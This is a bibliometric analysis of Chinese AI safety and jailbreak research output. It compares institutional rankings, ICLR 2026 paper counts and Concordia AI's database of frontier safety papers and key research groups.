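Tsinghua comes first or second in most of the relevant rankings, but none is specific to jailbreak research. ETO's table of AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, which uses whole counting, is the closest in subject.

| Organisation | Safety articles | Highly cited articles | Proportion highly cited | Citations per highly cited article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 126 | 20% | 366 |
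| Tsinghua | 588 | 145 | 25% | 163 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% | 211 |
| MIT | 452 | 86 | 19% | 287 |
| Stanford | 445 | 93 | 21% | 246 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% | 295 |

Tsinghua has 145 highly cited safety articles, more than any other organisation. A quarter of its safety articles are in the top tenth by citations, compared with 13.5% for China as a whole. But its highly cited articles average fewer citations than those of any other organisation in ETO's top ten. Carnegie Mellon's 126 have almost twice as many citations in total. Tsinghua seems to publish many well-cited safety articles but fewer of the most heavily cited ones, although a few famous papers can greatly raise an average like Carnegie Mellon's.

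Tsinghua is also the only mainland university among the ten organisations with the most safety articles, a list that includes five American universities. But at ICLR 2026, mainland universities took the first four places. Data Party THU counts 331 papers for Tsinghua, 240 for Shanghai Jiao Tong, 231 for Peking and 220 for Zhejiang. In Lopushanskyy's data, Zhejiang is third and Peking fourth. Small differences in how software read the title blocks could easily reverse the 11-paper gap between them in Data Party THU's list, but are much less likely to erase Tsinghua's lead of 91.

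The two rankings could differ because Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking do relatively little safety research, or because they started too recently to rank highly over the whole of 2019 to 2024. ETO's ranking also favors universities with long-standing work on subjects like fairness and explainability, in which American universities had a head start. It is therefore weak evidence about which of the four does the most jailbreak research.

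Tsinghua is not typical of mainland universities, so its record is probably better than the average mainland paper would suggest. It had 19 oral papers at ICLR 2026, more than any other institution, including Microsoft with 15 and MIT with 13. Oral papers made up 5.7% of its total, close to the American average of 5.9% and well above the Chinese average of 3.2%.

The four leading mainland universities had 1,022 appearances at ICLR between them, which is only 27% of the total for Chinese universities and institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had another 5%, and the remaining two thirds came from institutions that rarely feature in news stories about the conference. A count of jailbreak papers that covered only the famous universities could therefore miss most of the mainland's work.

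### Concordia AI's database

Concordia AI keeps a database that matches jailbreak research more closely than these rankings do. It collects papers and preprints on frontier AI safety with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", starting in April 2023. A paper qualifies only if it studies frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. This excludes many safety papers on smaller models, but probably few on jailbreaks, which mostly concern large language models.

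Concordia AI excludes work on AI security, such as protecting a model's internal data from theft. It includes work on robustness to adversarial attack, which is where it classifies jailbreaks. Someone searching Chinese sources would have to make the same distinction, because the term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security.

The database has grown quickly. The 2024 figures come from a later update, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The 2025 and 2026 figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

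| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures are for single months, and researchers tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines, but monthly output still seems to have roughly tripled since 2024. EconoTimes gives no separate figure for robustness or jailbreaks. In 2024 Chinese work focused mainly on alignment and robustness, and Concordia AI expected large numbers of papers on both to continue, giving jailbreaks as its example of robustness research.

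None of this gives China's share of the world's safety papers, because the database has no papers from other countries. Borrowing a denominator from another source would be risky. At 18 a month, Concordia AI's total for 2024 is about 216 papers. Dividing that by the 580 safety papers Silva found at ten conferences that year gives 37%, which is plausible but not meaningful, because Concordia AI includes preprints and papers from any venue. Concordia AI also uses a far narrower definition than ETO, whose growth figures imply about 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024, ten times as many.

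The number of safety papers at Silva's ten conferences rose by a factor of 2.2 between 2024 and 2025. Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese frontier safety papers doubled between 2024 and June 2025. Chinese safety research may therefore have grown about as fast as the field, which would leave China's share roughly unchanged. One month of data is too little to confirm this, particularly as preprints often appear months before the conference version.

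### Key research groups

Concordia AI also used the database to identify leading groups. It called the last two or three authors listed on each paper "anchor authors", because they probably guided the research. A group counted as a key group if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three papers. Eleven groups met that standard in May 2024. An earlier list used a lower standard and had 13.

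At least seven of the 11 were university groups: two each at Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and one at Fudan University in Shanghai. The others included Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia and the ByteDance team.

This method finds senior researchers who repeatedly work on safety, so it is more useful for deciding whom to invite to a workshop than for finding the universities with the most papers. A university where one professor supervised three papers has a key group, but a university where ten professors supervised two papers each does not. The method also favours large laboratories where the head is an author on most papers.

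The number of key groups rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024, although monthly output held fairly steady. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main focus. But part of the increase may be due to the longer period counted, since the database covered about 13 months in May and 20 in December. A professor who supervised a safety paper every six months would have had fewer than three papers in the first count and three in the second.

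By July 2026, 20 of China's 28 key frontier safety research groups (71%) were at universities, according to EconoTimes. This suggests that universities lead most of the country's frontier safety research, though the groups vary in size and the figure is not a share of papers. Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in 10, so whether it counts as a university matters more here than at ICLR, especially if authors who also hold university posts wrote many of those papers.

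### Jailbreak papers outside the famous universities

Most of the key groups in the spring 2024 report were in Beijing or Shanghai. That could reflect where the research happens, but the report also required three papers under one senior author, which undercounts places with many small groups. Groups of that size have the resources to study jailbreaks.

Individual papers show that at least some of the work happens elsewhere. Mao and colleagues wrote most of their survey in Kaifeng, at a university that appears in none of these rankings. The jailbreak paper at the top of the NDSS 2026 list has four authors from Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou. Concordia AI describes a red-teaming benchmark by Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, that covers the misuse of AI in chemistry. It also describes tests of risky model behaviour by a laboratory at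 Tianjin University. A Tsinghua group in Beijing studied jailbreaks of systems made up of several models.

These examples show that the institutions do jailbreak research, but there are too few to rank them. Zhejiang, which is strong in both machine learning and security, and Tsinghua, which has a record in safety, are good candidates for a high rank, though this is inferred from wider fields. If jailbreak papers were distributed among Chinese universities and institutes, excluding companies, as ICLR papers are, about two thirds would come from outside the four leading universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

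Concordia AI's database would be a good source for ranking mainland universities in jailbreak research. It already sorts papers by research direction, so someone could pick out the jailbreak papers from those on robustness and record the affiliations in their title blocks. A title search would be quicker, and Concordia AI used one to find 17 papers on agents in 2024, but it would miss jailbreak papers whose titles use other words. Calculating the universities' share of the world total would require the same search for papers from every other country.
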